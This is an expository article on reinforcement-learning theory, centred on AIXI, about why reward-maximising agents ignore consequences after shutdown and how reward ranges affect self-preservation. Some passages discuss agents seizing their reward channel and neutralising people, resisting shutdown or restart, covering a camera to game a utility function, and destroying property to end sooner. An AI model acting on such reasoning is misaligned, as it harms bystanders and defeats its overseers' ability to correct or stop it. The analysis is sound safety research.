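# Indifference to consequences after an agent's shutdown or episode end

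## Agents that value only what they will perceive

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent receives a number called the reward after each action and chooses its own actions to collect as much reward as it can. Once the agent is switched off, it receives no more reward, so later events cannot change the total it is trying to maximise, and it gives them no weight when it chooses. The agent is therefore indifferent to the aftermath, meaning everything that happens in the world after it stops running or after the last step whose reward it counts.

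This property is different from indifference about being switched off, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent can care a great deal about when someone switches it off without caring about what happens afterward.

Most of the theory concerns idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build these agents, but theorists can specify exactly what counts toward their objectives. That helps because the dispute over whether agents care what happens after shutdown or the end of an episode is largely about what their objectives include.

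### The loop of action and percept

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent as a system that exchanges symbols with an environment in numbered steps. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action. The environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives the probability of each possible percept.

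Hutter describes the agent and its environment as two computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent can learn about the environment only from the percepts.

A hypothetical agent runs a small warehouse for ten steps. At each step it can ship a crate, and it then receives a percept containing an image of the loading bay and a reward of 1 if a crate went out or 0 if none did. After the tenth percept, the owner switches the agent off. People go on working in the warehouse, and whatever the agent left on the floor is still there.

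What the agent maximises is called value, the expected sum of the rewards still to come:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\, r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m \mid h_{<k} \,\right]$$

Here $k$ is the current step, $h_{<k}$ is the history before it, $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ is the environment, and $r_k$ to $r_m$ are the rewards from the current step through step $m$, the last one that counts. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability under $\pi$ and $\mu$. In the warehouse, $m$ is 10, so if shipping always succeeds, the value of shipping at every step is 10 at the start and 6 after four crates have shipped. The sum excludes rewards already received because no choice can change them.

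Hutter finds the best policy by working backwards. He sets the value after step $m$ to zero and finds the action with the highest expected reward at step $m$. At each earlier step, he adds the expected reward for that step to the value already computed for the steps after it.

The procedure can be applied to a variant of the warehouse in which the conveyor belt is worn and an attempt to ship succeeds only half the time. The agent can spend one step repairing the belt, earning nothing in that step, and every later attempt then succeeds. At step ten, a repair would bring 0 and an attempt to ship brings an expected 0.5, so the agent ships. The two options tie at 1 at step nine, and repair is better at every earlier step. The agent therefore repairs the belt at step one, where a repair is worth nine crates and an attempt to ship is worth 8.5 (an expected half a crate now, plus the eight it can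 still ship if it repairs the belt at step two).

This agent is patient in that it gives up reward now for more reward later, although it places no value on step eleven. An agent that counted only the next reward would never repair the belt. That narrower condition is called myopia, and an agent can be indifferent to what happens after its last step without being myopic. Hutter illustrates this with chess. If the only reward comes with a win at the end of the game, an agent that maximises only the next reward plays very badly, while one that looks ahead much further than the length of a game plays to win.

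### Episodes, horizons and discounting

The horizon, which is set in the agent's objective, is the last step whose reward counts. Termination is the point after which the agent receives no percepts and takes no actions. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death the same way. In the warehouse, the horizon falls when the owner switches the agent off, but the horizon and termination can happen at different times. In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, one speaker suggests that an agent that ignores all rewards past its horizon is as good as dead at that point. The other replies that programmers set the horizon in advance, whereas an accident can destroy the agent on any day.

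An episode is a stretch of steps whose rewards count together when the agent chooses an action or when a training procedure reinforces one. The ten steps in the warehouse make up one episode. An agent may also go through many episodes in a row, as a chess program does when it plays game after game. Hutter shows that if the episodes are independent, meaning that nothing done in one affects the probabilities in another, the best action depends only on the current episode, and a longer horizon does not change it.

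That result can mislead. A chess agent with a long horizon ignores the next game only because it cannot influence it. If something carried over between games, such as an opponent's fatigue, the agent would start to plan for it. An agent whose objective ends with the current game would still ignore the next one, even if it could influence it. As long as the games are independent, nobody could tell these two agents apart by watching them play.

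Many designs have no fixed last step and use discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with delay. The agent maximises the expected value of $r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tenth crate counts for about 0.39 times as much as the first. According to Hutter, one reason to discount is that it is uncertain how long the agent will last. If it survives each cycle with probability $\gamma$, these are the right weights for its future rewards.

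An agent that discounts future rewards has no sharp horizon, so theorists refer to an effective horizon. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) puts it at $1/(1-\gamma)$, a rule of thumb that gives 20 cycles when $\gamma$ is 0.95. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it relative to a tolerance, so that rewards beyond the horizon can change the total by no more than that tolerance. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the steps after the twentieth still carry 36 per cent of the total weight, and the remainder falls below 1 per cent only after 90 steps. The weight reaches exactly zero only where a hard horizon or the agent's termination cuts off the sum.

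Legg and Hutter lean towards giving an agent the longest possible horizon, since for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. But Hutter also gives an example in which an unlimited horizon leaves the agent with no reward. In it, $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, at reward 0, entitle a worker to $l$ days of holiday, at reward 1 each. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days works for 10 and rests for 100. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would earn it only about 73. One more day of work always earns more than one extra day of holiday, so an agent with an unlimited lifetime keeps postponing the holiday and works forever.

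Hutter considers a compromise in which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. He does not settle the question, and it remains open. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that for tasks of unlimited length no trade-off between near and distant rewards is uniquely optimal, so somebody has to choose a discounting scheme. An agent's designers must therefore decide how far ahead it looks, however intelligent it is.

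### AIXI, the idealised learner

So far the warehouse agent has known $\mu$, the true probabilities of its percepts, but real agents don't know these. To address this, Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it.

AIXI treats every such program as a hypothesis. Each program reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. AIXI throws out the programs whose output contradicts the history so far and gives each survivor a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. Every additional bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses dominate. It then takes the action that begins the policy $\pi$ with the largest weighted total,

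$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \, V^{\pi q}_{km}$$

where $V^{\pi q}_{km}$ is the reward that $\pi$ would collect from step $k$ to step $m$ if $q$ were the environment. After the next percept the whole calculation starts again with fewer programs.

Suppose the warehouse agent has shipped three crates and received three rewards. One program prints a 1 whenever the agent ships a crate. Another prints a 1 for the first three crates and a 0 for every crate after that. AIXI keeps both programs because both fit the history, but it gives the second less weight because that program is longer: it has to store the number three and a change of rule. If the fourth crate brings no reward, AIXI discards the first program.

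As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in a given environment. Hutter gives the example of a world in which the first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever, with no clue beforehand as to which. No agent can do well both in that world and in one where the two outcomes are swapped.

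AIXI is also incomputable, so nobody will run it. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, defend studying such ideals by arguing that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to them, but they warn against reading too much into the results for practical systems. That warning applies less than usual to the question of whether an agent values what happens after the episode ends, because a warehouse agent with a small lookup table and AIXI with infinite computing power can maximise the same sum of rewards, which stops at step ten. Whether a trained system actually maximises such a sum is an empirical question.

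### A stream of percepts, or a world with the agent in it

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a theory of which percepts the agent will receive. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from body, because it treats its policy as fixed and unaffected by anything in the environment. They mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is computing him.

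*The Problem with AIXI* objects more sharply that an agent of this type "treats its perceptual stream as its universe". Its hypotheses can still include a physical world, because a program that simulates a whole warehouse may be the shortest way to output the right camera images, but the simulated warehouse serves only to predict percepts. AIXI's defender in the dialogue answers that its hypotheses include every computable possibility, so AIXI can think anything a more down-to-earth agent can. The critic replies that AIXI ranks hypotheses by how simply they produce the percept stream, and that the simplest such program need not describe a world in which the agent is one breakable object among others. This reply seems right as far as it goes, though the critic concedes that nobody had yet shown the alternative to work better.

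The alternative is to frame hypotheses about a physical world that contains the agent. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* restates learning as the problem of using sensory data to infer a universe that embeds and computes the agent. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* formalizes this approach with hypotheses that cover both physical states and computations, and with a mathematical method for determining which computations the physical universe is running. An agent can then ask where it is in the universe. A theory of the warehouse in this style would describe the floor, the crates, the computer in the back office and the owner's hand on its switch, and it would cover step eleven as fully as step ten.

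Better hypotheses do not by themselves make the agent value what happens at step eleven, because its beliefs are separate from its values. Everitt and Hutter's notation keeps the two separate. They write the agent's utility function, the rule that scores possible futures, as a function of the sequence of actions and percepts. The usual discounted sum of rewards is one example. They write the human designer's utility as a function of the sequence of world states, whether or not the agent perceives them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of reward to a much wider class of utility functions, which also take only the interaction history as input. Any utility function restricted to that input is percept-based.

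The warehouse agent could therefore have a complete and correct physical theory of the building at step eleven, including its own switched-off computer, and still evaluate the future only by the ten rewards it receives before then. Critics have called this outlook preference solipsism. Theorists also disagree about how such an agent should represent its own death.

Two arguments disagree about whether an agent that values only what it will perceive is safe. One holds that it will be short-sighted, unambitious and comparatively safe, because it gains nothing from the world after its last step and so has no use for power or plans that would outlast it. The other holds that it will be reckless, and that slowly building harms will escape notice, because the agent has no reason to avoid damage that arrives after its last step.

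## Why nothing after the last percept carries weight

Both arguments rest on the premise that the agent gives no weight to anything after its last percept. For an agent that maximises a sum of rewards, this follows in a few lines from the definition of value.

### From a sum of rewards to a weight of zero

In full, the value of a policy at the first step is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \sum_{e_{1:m}} (r_1 + \dots + r_m)\; P^{\pi}_{\mu}(e_{1:m})$$

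The sum covers every possible sequence of $m$ percepts, $e_{1:m}$, and $P^{\pi}_{\mu}$ gives the probability of each sequence when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. The policy appears only in these probabilities, so it can change the value only by making some sequences more likely than others.

To bring in the aftermath, let $z$ be a complete description of the world after step $m$. Each possible future then consists of a sequence of percepts and an aftermath, and the expected reward is

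$$\sum_{e_{1:m}} \sum_{z} (r_1 + \dots + r_m)\; P^{\pi}_{\mu}(e_{1:m}, z)$$

The rewards do not depend on $z$. For any sequence of percepts, the joint probabilities of that sequence and each possible aftermath add up to the probability of the sequence, so $z$ drops out, leaving the first formula. Two policies that give every percept sequence the same probability therefore have the same value, even if their aftermaths differ. Setting $m$ later than the shutdown doesn't change this, because no percepts arrive after the shutdown and so there is no further reward to add.

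Suppose that a valve in the warehouse basement is corroding. Unless the agent seals it, it will burst after step ten, when the owner has already switched the agent off. Sealing the valve takes one step, and no crate goes out in that step. The agent can therefore ship nine crates and leave a sound valve, or ship ten and leave a flood that does damage $D$, measured in crates. If the agent gave the aftermath a weight $w$, sealing would score 9 and not sealing would score $10 - wD$. It would seal the valve only if

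$$wD > 1$$

With $w = 0.01$, the agent seals the valve against any damage worth more than a hundred crates. Even with a weight of one in a million, it would seal the valve if the damage were large enough. But an agent that maximises the sum of its ten rewards has $w = 0$, so no amount of damage would make it seal the valve. Better information doesn't change this. If the flood has probability $p$, the condition becomes $pwD > 1$, which fails at $w = 0$ even when the flood is certain.

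The same preference appears in the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. It rates agents by the same weighted average of rewards that AIXI maximises. In the warehouse example, an agent that gave up a crate to save the basement would score lower than one that let the basement flood.

A weight of zero gives the agent no reason to cause a flood either. If it could seal the valve without losing a step, it would earn ten crates whether or not it did so, and its rule for breaking ties would decide. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs an extreme case for a version of AIXI that counts only its first $m$ rewards. The construction uses an odd programming language in which every program begins with $m$ bits, and each bit determines whether the agent's two actions swap their effects at one step. Averaged over these bits,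 every sequence of actions brings the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The paper concedes that such a language is unnatural, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the language stays the same. Ties over the aftermath don't require an unnatural language, because they arise whenever two policies bring equal reward and differ only in what they leave behind.

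### Four sources of the indifference

Several things can make an agent ignore consequences that come after its shutdown or the end of its episode. If a designer removes one cause, another may still keep the weight the agent gives those consequences at or near zero.

One reason is that the utility function takes only the agent's actions and percepts as input. Replacing the reward with something richer does not necessarily change this. *Universal agents and utility functions* proposes a utility function that assigns a value to every possible future history of the agent. Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) objects that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see. The function can penalise actions that look like cheating, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the list of penalties.

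Mennen instead scores the hypotheses themselves, moving the rewards inside AIXI's sum over programs and replacing them with a utility $U(q, a_{1:m})$ of the program $q$ and the agent's actions. The value of $U$ is based on everything that happens when the agent takes those actions in that program. If the program simulates the basement, $U$ can depend on the amount of water in it, whether or not a camera is pointing that way. This change of utility function does remove the restriction to percepts.

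This change is demanding, however, because a proposal of this kind assumes a utility function that already covers every computable ontology (every computable way of dividing the world into things), as a commenter under *Save the princess a tale of AIXI and utility* notes. One program might represent the basement as a list of rooms and another as a cloud of particles, and $U$ would have to identify the flood in both. The commenter accepts that the proposal works if the agent is outside a computable world, but doubts that it works in a world at least as complex as the agent.

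A hard horizon is another source of this indifference, and it can remain after Mennen's change. An agent could care about the basement itself and still give no weight to anything after step ten. Mennen runs into a related difficulty with the version of AIXI that looks only a fixed distance ahead. Its utility function was supposed to receive everything needed to determine what happens, but it lacks every action after the last step considered. A designer can remove a hard horizon by extending the period that the utility function covers. This also changes the utility function, but it is separate from letting the function take the world as input.

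Steep discounting has a weaker effect. Suppose that the owner leaves the agent running, that the flood costs it $D$ crates at step eleven, and that the agent halves the weight of each reward for every step of delay. At step one, a crate at step eleven counts for 1/1,024 of a crate now. If the agent can seal the valve only at step one, it does so only when $D$ is above 1,024. If it can wait until step ten, when the flood is one step away, $D$ above 2 is enough. In both cases, the agent seals the valve if the damage is large enough, so the weight is not zero. A designer can make the agent less short-sighted about rewards it will still receive by choosing a gentler discount, but no discount rate gives weight to rewards it will never receive.

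The remaining source of indifference is the agent's beliefs, and no utility function can remove it. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts for a while and then print nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the agent cannot filter these programs out in advance, because no algorithm can identify all of them. The end of the output can be interpreted as the agent's death, or only as the end of the program's predictions. Under either interpretation, the output contains no flood at step eleven for a utility function to score.

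The program might still represent the flood internally, and commenters under *The Problem with AIXI* argued about this. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the dialogue, held that a program that halts is closer to a prediction that everything ends, AIXI included, than to a prediction of what a world without AIXI would look like. A commenter called Cyan replied that the hypotheses are programs that model the whole universe, and that these can certainly represent states of the world in which the agent does not exist.

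Cyan seems right about what a program can contain, and Wyeth later added in the same discussion that some programs run forever without producing any more output. Such a program could keep computing the basement after its last percept. But AIXI weighs programs only by their length and their fit with the percepts. If two equally short programs agree on the first ten percepts and disagree about the flood, AIXI gives them equal weight, and no later percept will change that. The shortest program may well get the flood right, since laws of physics that explain ten steps in the warehouse usually cover the eleventh. If it does not, the designer has to change the agent's hypotheses, for instance to the physical ones proposed by Soares and by Kosoy and Appel.

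### Forecasts, cut-off dates and endless lives

Suppose that at step three the camera shows the agent an engineer's report forecasting a flood after step ten unless someone seals the valve. The agent's percepts now include a prediction of the aftermath, but this doesn't change what an agent that sums rewards will do. It becomes more confident that the flood is coming, but it still compares ten crates with nine and leaves the valve alone.

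A utility function that takes the whole history as input could score the forecast. Suppose it subtracts five crates if the latest image forecasts a flood. The agent then scores 9 if it seals the valve and 5 if it doesn't. If it can also cover the camera lens without losing a step, it will do that instead and score 10, because the utility function depends on the image and not on the flood itself.

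A more careful utility function could estimate the probability of a flood from the entire record of actions and percepts, and subtract five times that probability. If the estimate is 0.8 while the valve is unsealed, leaving it scores 6 and sealing it still scores 9 (assuming that sealing removes the risk entirely). Covering the lens no longer helps, because the record still shows that nobody sealed the valve. More generally, when the estimate uses the agent's own beliefs, the agent cannot expect to lower it without making a flood less likely. This is because, under any given policy, the average estimate the agent expects to reach later equals the probability it assigns to a flood now. The agent therefore makes the same choices as one that directly values a dry basement.

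This case shows that restricting the input to percepts is not enough to make an agent ignore the aftermath. The utility function must also score the percepts for their own sake, as a sum of rewards does. A commenter called jimrandomh made a similar point under *The Problem with AIXI*. He wrote that a utility function limited to a sensory channel must either be wrong or have "a second induction system hidden inside it". The careful function above has such a system, because it must infer the state of the basement from the record, which the agent's own learning already does.

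An agent that values states of the world only up to a certain date is also indifferent to what happens afterward, but it can give weight to events it never perceives. Suppose it counts the undamaged crates in the building at every step through step ten. It would give weight to a flood at step five in a basement with no camera, whereas an agent that sums rewards would ignore that flood unless the water slowed its shipping. It would give no weight to a flood at step eleven.

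The two agents respond differently to a later date. Suppose the flood ruins one crate at each step from step eleven onwards, and the owner switches the agent off after step ten. If the date moves to step twelve, the agent that values the building counts two ruined crates against the one it would lose by sealing the valve, so it seals the valve. The agent that sums rewards does not change its behaviour when its horizon moves to step twelve, because there are no rewards after shutdown.

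Now suppose that the owner never switches the agent off, and that a flood at step eleven would stop all shipping for three steps. The agent seals the valve, giving up one crate to save three. It has the same kind of objective as before, and the only difference is that it expects to receive percepts after the flood. It would still give no weight to a flood in a neighbour's basement that never affected its rewards. If the agent were wrong about its future and the owner switched it off after step ten, it would already have sealed the valve. Observers would think the agent was careful, although it had sealed the valve only to protect shipments it expected to make later.

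AIXI's designers can make it look ahead as far as they like. Hutter favours what he calls the universal discount, which multiplies the reward at step $k$ by $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $k$. Some very large numbers have very short programs, so some extremely distant steps keep substantial weight, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. Such an agent is about as far-sighted as a reward maximiser can be, yet it would give no weight to anything that happened after its last percept.

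Conversely, an agent can be myopic even though its percepts never end. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* discusses an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, so its horizon moves forward as it ages. In the warehouse, an agent that counts the current step and the next four would first give weight to a flood at step eleven when it reached step seven. That would be too late if the valve had rusted solid at step six.

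Planning without a limit can lead to endless postponement, as with Hutter's worker who never takes the holiday. Wyeth and Hutter describe a simpler case, an environment that gives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which the agent first takes a certain action. Waiting one more step always yields a slightly higher reward, so no policy is best. To rule out such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. If there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, then for any tolerance there is a step after which nothing can change the utility by more than that tolerance. Mennen's variant uses a similar condition. Even an agent that expects to live forever must therefore give the distant future less and less weight if its designers want to guarantee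 that a best policy exists. They can make this decline as slow as they choose, whereas the drop to zero at an agent's last percept is immediate.

### The charge of preference solipsism

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger calls AIXI a preference solipsist, meaning that everything it ultimately values is in its own inputs. He considers this one of three symptoms of AIXI's Cartesian dualism. The other two are that AIXI cannot properly conceive of its own death and would not improve its own hardware. He expects preference solipsism to be especially dangerous. He argues that, given enough time, AIXI would work out that it could best maximise its reward by seizing the button that delivers it and neutralising anyone who might interfere.

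The charge of solipsism covers more than indifference to the aftermath. An agent that values only its rewards gives no weight to a flood at step three in a building it will never see, as long as the flood doesn't affect those rewards. It ignores the flood at step eleven for the same reason. The agent that counts undamaged crates until step ten is indifferent to the aftermath but is not a solipsist.

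In the discussion under the dialogue, jimrandomh agreed that a utility function over a sensory channel is hopeless, but saw no reason why agents that learn the way AIXI does had to have one. He argued that if the utility function took a model of the world as its input, the agent could find itself in that model, and only the hard problem of choosing the right utility function would remain. Others doubted that anyone could build this. The commenter matheist asked how a designer could make a utility function correspond to the world when the agent has immediate access only to its perceptions. Houshalter did not know how to begin writing a program that could find a copy of itself in a model of the universe, or a function that could assign a sensible utility to the state of an arbitrary computer program.

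These are serious engineering problems, but they don't show that an agent must value only its percepts. An agent's beliefs about a basement it cannot see also come entirely from its percepts, but they can still be about the basement.

Gunnar Zarncke replied that people are similar, since human reasoning also starts from built-in priorities. Bensinger answered that an agent that values things outside its own head would not tamper with itself to produce happy delusions, because it would not expect this to improve the world. People do sometimes prefer a comfortable illusion, but they also buy life insurance, which pays out only after they die, so at least some human preferences give weight to what happens afterward.

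Bensinger's description of AIXI's values is accurate, since it follows from the reward sum. He traces the problem to how AIXI forms hypotheses, but this diagnosis is less secure. The dialogue argues that an agent whose thoughts are all about its own inputs cannot easily have preferences about a natural universe. Yet Mennen's variant keeps AIXI's method of learning and gains values about the outside world through a change to the utility function alone.

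Changing only the hypotheses does not have the same effect. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which assumes that the same rules generate both its actions and its percepts. It still maximises the expected sum of rewards, so in the warehouse it would ship the tenth crate and leave the valve unsealed.

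## What the agent's own ending is worth to it

An agent that gives no weight to what happens after its end can still care about when it ends. The warehouse agent's sum of rewards excludes the flood after shutdown, but a shutdown at step four removes seven rewards from that sum. The agent's objective therefore gives its ending a value of zero, even though no designer specified one. Whether ending is better or worse than continuing depends on the rewards the agent would otherwise have received.

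### Probabilities that add up to less than one

In ordinary probability theory, the chances of all the possible next percepts add up to 1. AIXI's beliefs don't meet this condition. Suppose that the programs holding 60 per cent of its weight print a percept with a shipped crate next, programs holding 30 per cent print one without, and the remaining 10 per cent print nothing more. The percepts then have a total probability of 0.9. A rule that assigns probabilities in this way, with a total that may fall below 1, is called a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h_{<t}$ and an action $a_t$, it is

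$$L_{\nu}(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

AIXI cannot filter out the silent programs, so the shortfall remains. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a standard way to restore the total to 1, which is to add a symbol that is not one of the percepts and give it the missing probability. The extra symbol still needs an interpretation.

Martin and colleagues interpret a semimeasure's loss, the amount by which its probabilities for the next percept fall short of one, as the agent's probability of death. They reason that a policy can choose an action only after a history that ends with a percept, so if the percept never comes, the interaction stops. This interpretation is very general, since for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with those losses.

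### Death as an endless reward of zero

Death can also be modelled as a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept at every step, whatever it does. The designer must choose the reward in that percept. Martin and colleagues prove that, for any agent that maximises expected reward, a reward of zero makes this model equivalent to one in which the percepts stop.

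The proof constructs a second environment. Wherever the original might produce no percept, the second produces a special death percept with reward 0, with probability equal to the loss, and repeats it forever. Histories without the death percept have the same probability in both environments, and histories with it add only zeros to the sum of rewards. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the agent behaves identically in them.

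For the warehouse agent, losing power after step three is worth the same as staying on for the last seven steps and receiving a reward of 0 at each. The agent behaves as if death had a value of 0, even though nothing in its design specifies that value and it needs no concept of death.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the warehouse agent receives 0.9 at every step for keeping the building open, and can pull out its own power cable at the start of any step. Running for all ten steps brings 9, pulling the cable at step four brings 2.7, and pulling it at step one brings 0, so the agent leaves the cable alone. The owner then subtracts 1 from every reward, perhaps to make the figures look like running costs, and the agent receives −0.1 per step. Running for all ten steps now brings −1, and pulling the cable at step four brings −0.3. Pulling it at step one still brings 0, so the agent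 does that.

Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is ever negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a nonzero value. Without such an alternative, living and dying could have equal value. If every reward is negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available. If rewards can be positive or negative, the agent compares the highest total reward it can still expect with zero, the value of death. The paper's epigraph is Hume's remark that misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation", which for this agent means that its expected remaining reward is below zero.

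The result is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that designers can rescale rewards freely without changing the best policy, as long as the environment's probabilities add up to 1. The reason for this condition is clear if $T$ stands for the number of rewards the agent receives before it ends. Adding $d$ to each reward changes the value of a policy from $V$ to

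$$V + d\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

If every policy runs for ten steps, adding $d$ to every reward changes each policy's return by $10d$, so their order stays the same. If some policies end sooner, the constant acts as a reward or penalty for each step the agent keeps running. In the warehouse, $d = -1$ lowers the return of the policy that keeps running by ten but doesn't change the return of the policy that pulls the cable at once. With discounting, each step counts toward the episode length $T$ by its discount weight. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the order of the policies, because zero stays at zero.

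The theorems cover only certain death, but the same formula governs risks. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance*, describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first brings a reward of 1 and is safe. The second brings 2, but each time the agent takes it there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always choosing the safe action is worth

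$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

An agent that always takes the risky action reaches its $t$-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$, so that policy is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The agent plays safe. But if the designer subtracts 0.6 from both rewards, leaving 0.4 and 1.4, the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47. The agent now accepts a 50% chance of death at every step, although all its rewards are still positive and it would still refuse certain death. Its willingness to risk death changes gradually with the constant subtracted, with no special change when the rewards cross zero.

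Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range sets an agent's drive to preserve itself, which affects whether it resists an operator's stop button. They tentatively suggest using the range as a safety device. Existing "tripwire" proposals specify a condition that shuts an AI system down when it becomes dangerous, but a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around the condition. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition. From the start, ending would be worth more to it than continuing, so it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence.

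They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. Indifference to the aftermath makes this harder. The warehouse agent with −0.1 per step would burn the building down if that ended its percepts one step sooner than pulling the cable, because the fire damage would not affect its total reward. It would also have reason to stop the owner from restarting it, since a restart would bring more negative rewards. The proposal also assumes that the agent becomes able to end itself before it becomes able to do serious harm. An agent locked in with no cable within reach has a motive to acquire whatever abilities it needs to get out.

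### What survival teaches

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues show that this estimate goes to zero in an environment with no risk of death, as it should. It can also go to zero in a dangerous environment.

They compare the true hypothesis, a dangerous environment, with its safe counterpart, which distributes the missing probability proportionally among the percepts so that the interaction never ends. Whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it, the safe hypothesis gains weight relative to the dangerous one because it gave the new percept a higher probability. Only the agent's death could shift the odds the other way, and the agent cannot learn from that. They call this an observation selection effect.

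The safe counterpart of the perilous environment is a world in which the second action always gives a reward of 2 and never kills the agent. Suppose an agent considers only these two hypotheses and initially gives the dangerous one a probability of 0.7 and the safe one 0.3. Always taking the second action is then worth $0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.3 \times 2$, or about 1.07, which is slightly better than playing safe, so the agent takes the risk. If it survives once, its probability for the dangerous hypothesis falls to 0.54. After ten survivals it is about 0.002, while the true chance of dying at the next step is still one half.

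Each update is rational. A spectator who saw only this agent and began with the same odds would reach the same conclusion. But an agent's record can't include its own failure, while a spectator watching 1,024 such agents would expect to see 1,023 of them end within ten steps.

Martin and colleagues go further and prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death falls to zero in the limit, whatever the true risk. The proof depends on how AIXI weights programs, so it doesn't carry over to every agent that learns by Bayes' rule. An agent that faces an even chance of death at every step will almost certainly die before its estimate gets close to zero. But the estimate drifts down while the agent survives, and this makes a lucky agent bolder than one that knows the risk.

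All this applies only to dangers the agent faces. In the paper's example, an agent can either stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. AIXI never jumps. As long as it stays put, the dangerous environment and its safe counterpart predict the same percepts, so its experience favours neither. It becomes certain that it will go on living but still believes that the cliff might kill it.

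The outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs. In the perilous environment, an agent that initially gave the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 0.8 would value the risky policy at about 0.93. It would play safe forever and never revise the figure. If it started at 0.7, it would end up either dead or nearly convinced that it was never in danger.

### Whether AIXI thinks it is immortal

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that AIXI is implicitly certain it cannot die. He suggests it might drop an anvil on its own computer, expecting to keep seeing the laboratory, or to see it more clearly without the gritty camera lens in the way.

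AIXI's older mathematical definition mishandles endings because, as Leike and Hutter explain, it counts reward only in futures that go on forever. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a case in which one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and the other brings a tiny reward and the environment continues forever. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the 1. The older AIXI takes the tiny reward, because the first action leads to no future that it counts. This defect makes the agent give up far too much reward to avoid ending, so it doesn't explain why an agent would drop an anvil on itself. The newer definition removes the defect by adding up rewards step by step.

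Under the newer definition, AIXI can expect its own death, so the literal charge that it cannot represent its own ending fails. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth points out that Bensinger's dialogue considers programs that halt but overlooks programs that stop producing output without halting. He argues that this can be viewed as death and that AIXI may consider it likely in some cases. Bensinger wrote under the dialogue that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death.

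Bensinger also makes a weaker claim that is harder to dismiss, which is that AIXI can represent its death but will give it far too little probability. He argues that a program that prints everything AIXI has seen and then stops needs an extra rule for stopping, so there will always be a shorter program that prints the same things and carries on. He compares predicting an end to predicting that a long series of numbers will continue with the word "pineapple".

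Cyan disagreed about which programs are shorter, arguing that a program that simulates the physical world, including the computer, already has rules for what an anvil does to circuits. It would need a special exemption for the computer to make the agent's experiences survive the anvil. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program to which AIXI gives substantial weight must single out the computer anyway, because it has to know where in the simulated world to read AIXI's percepts.

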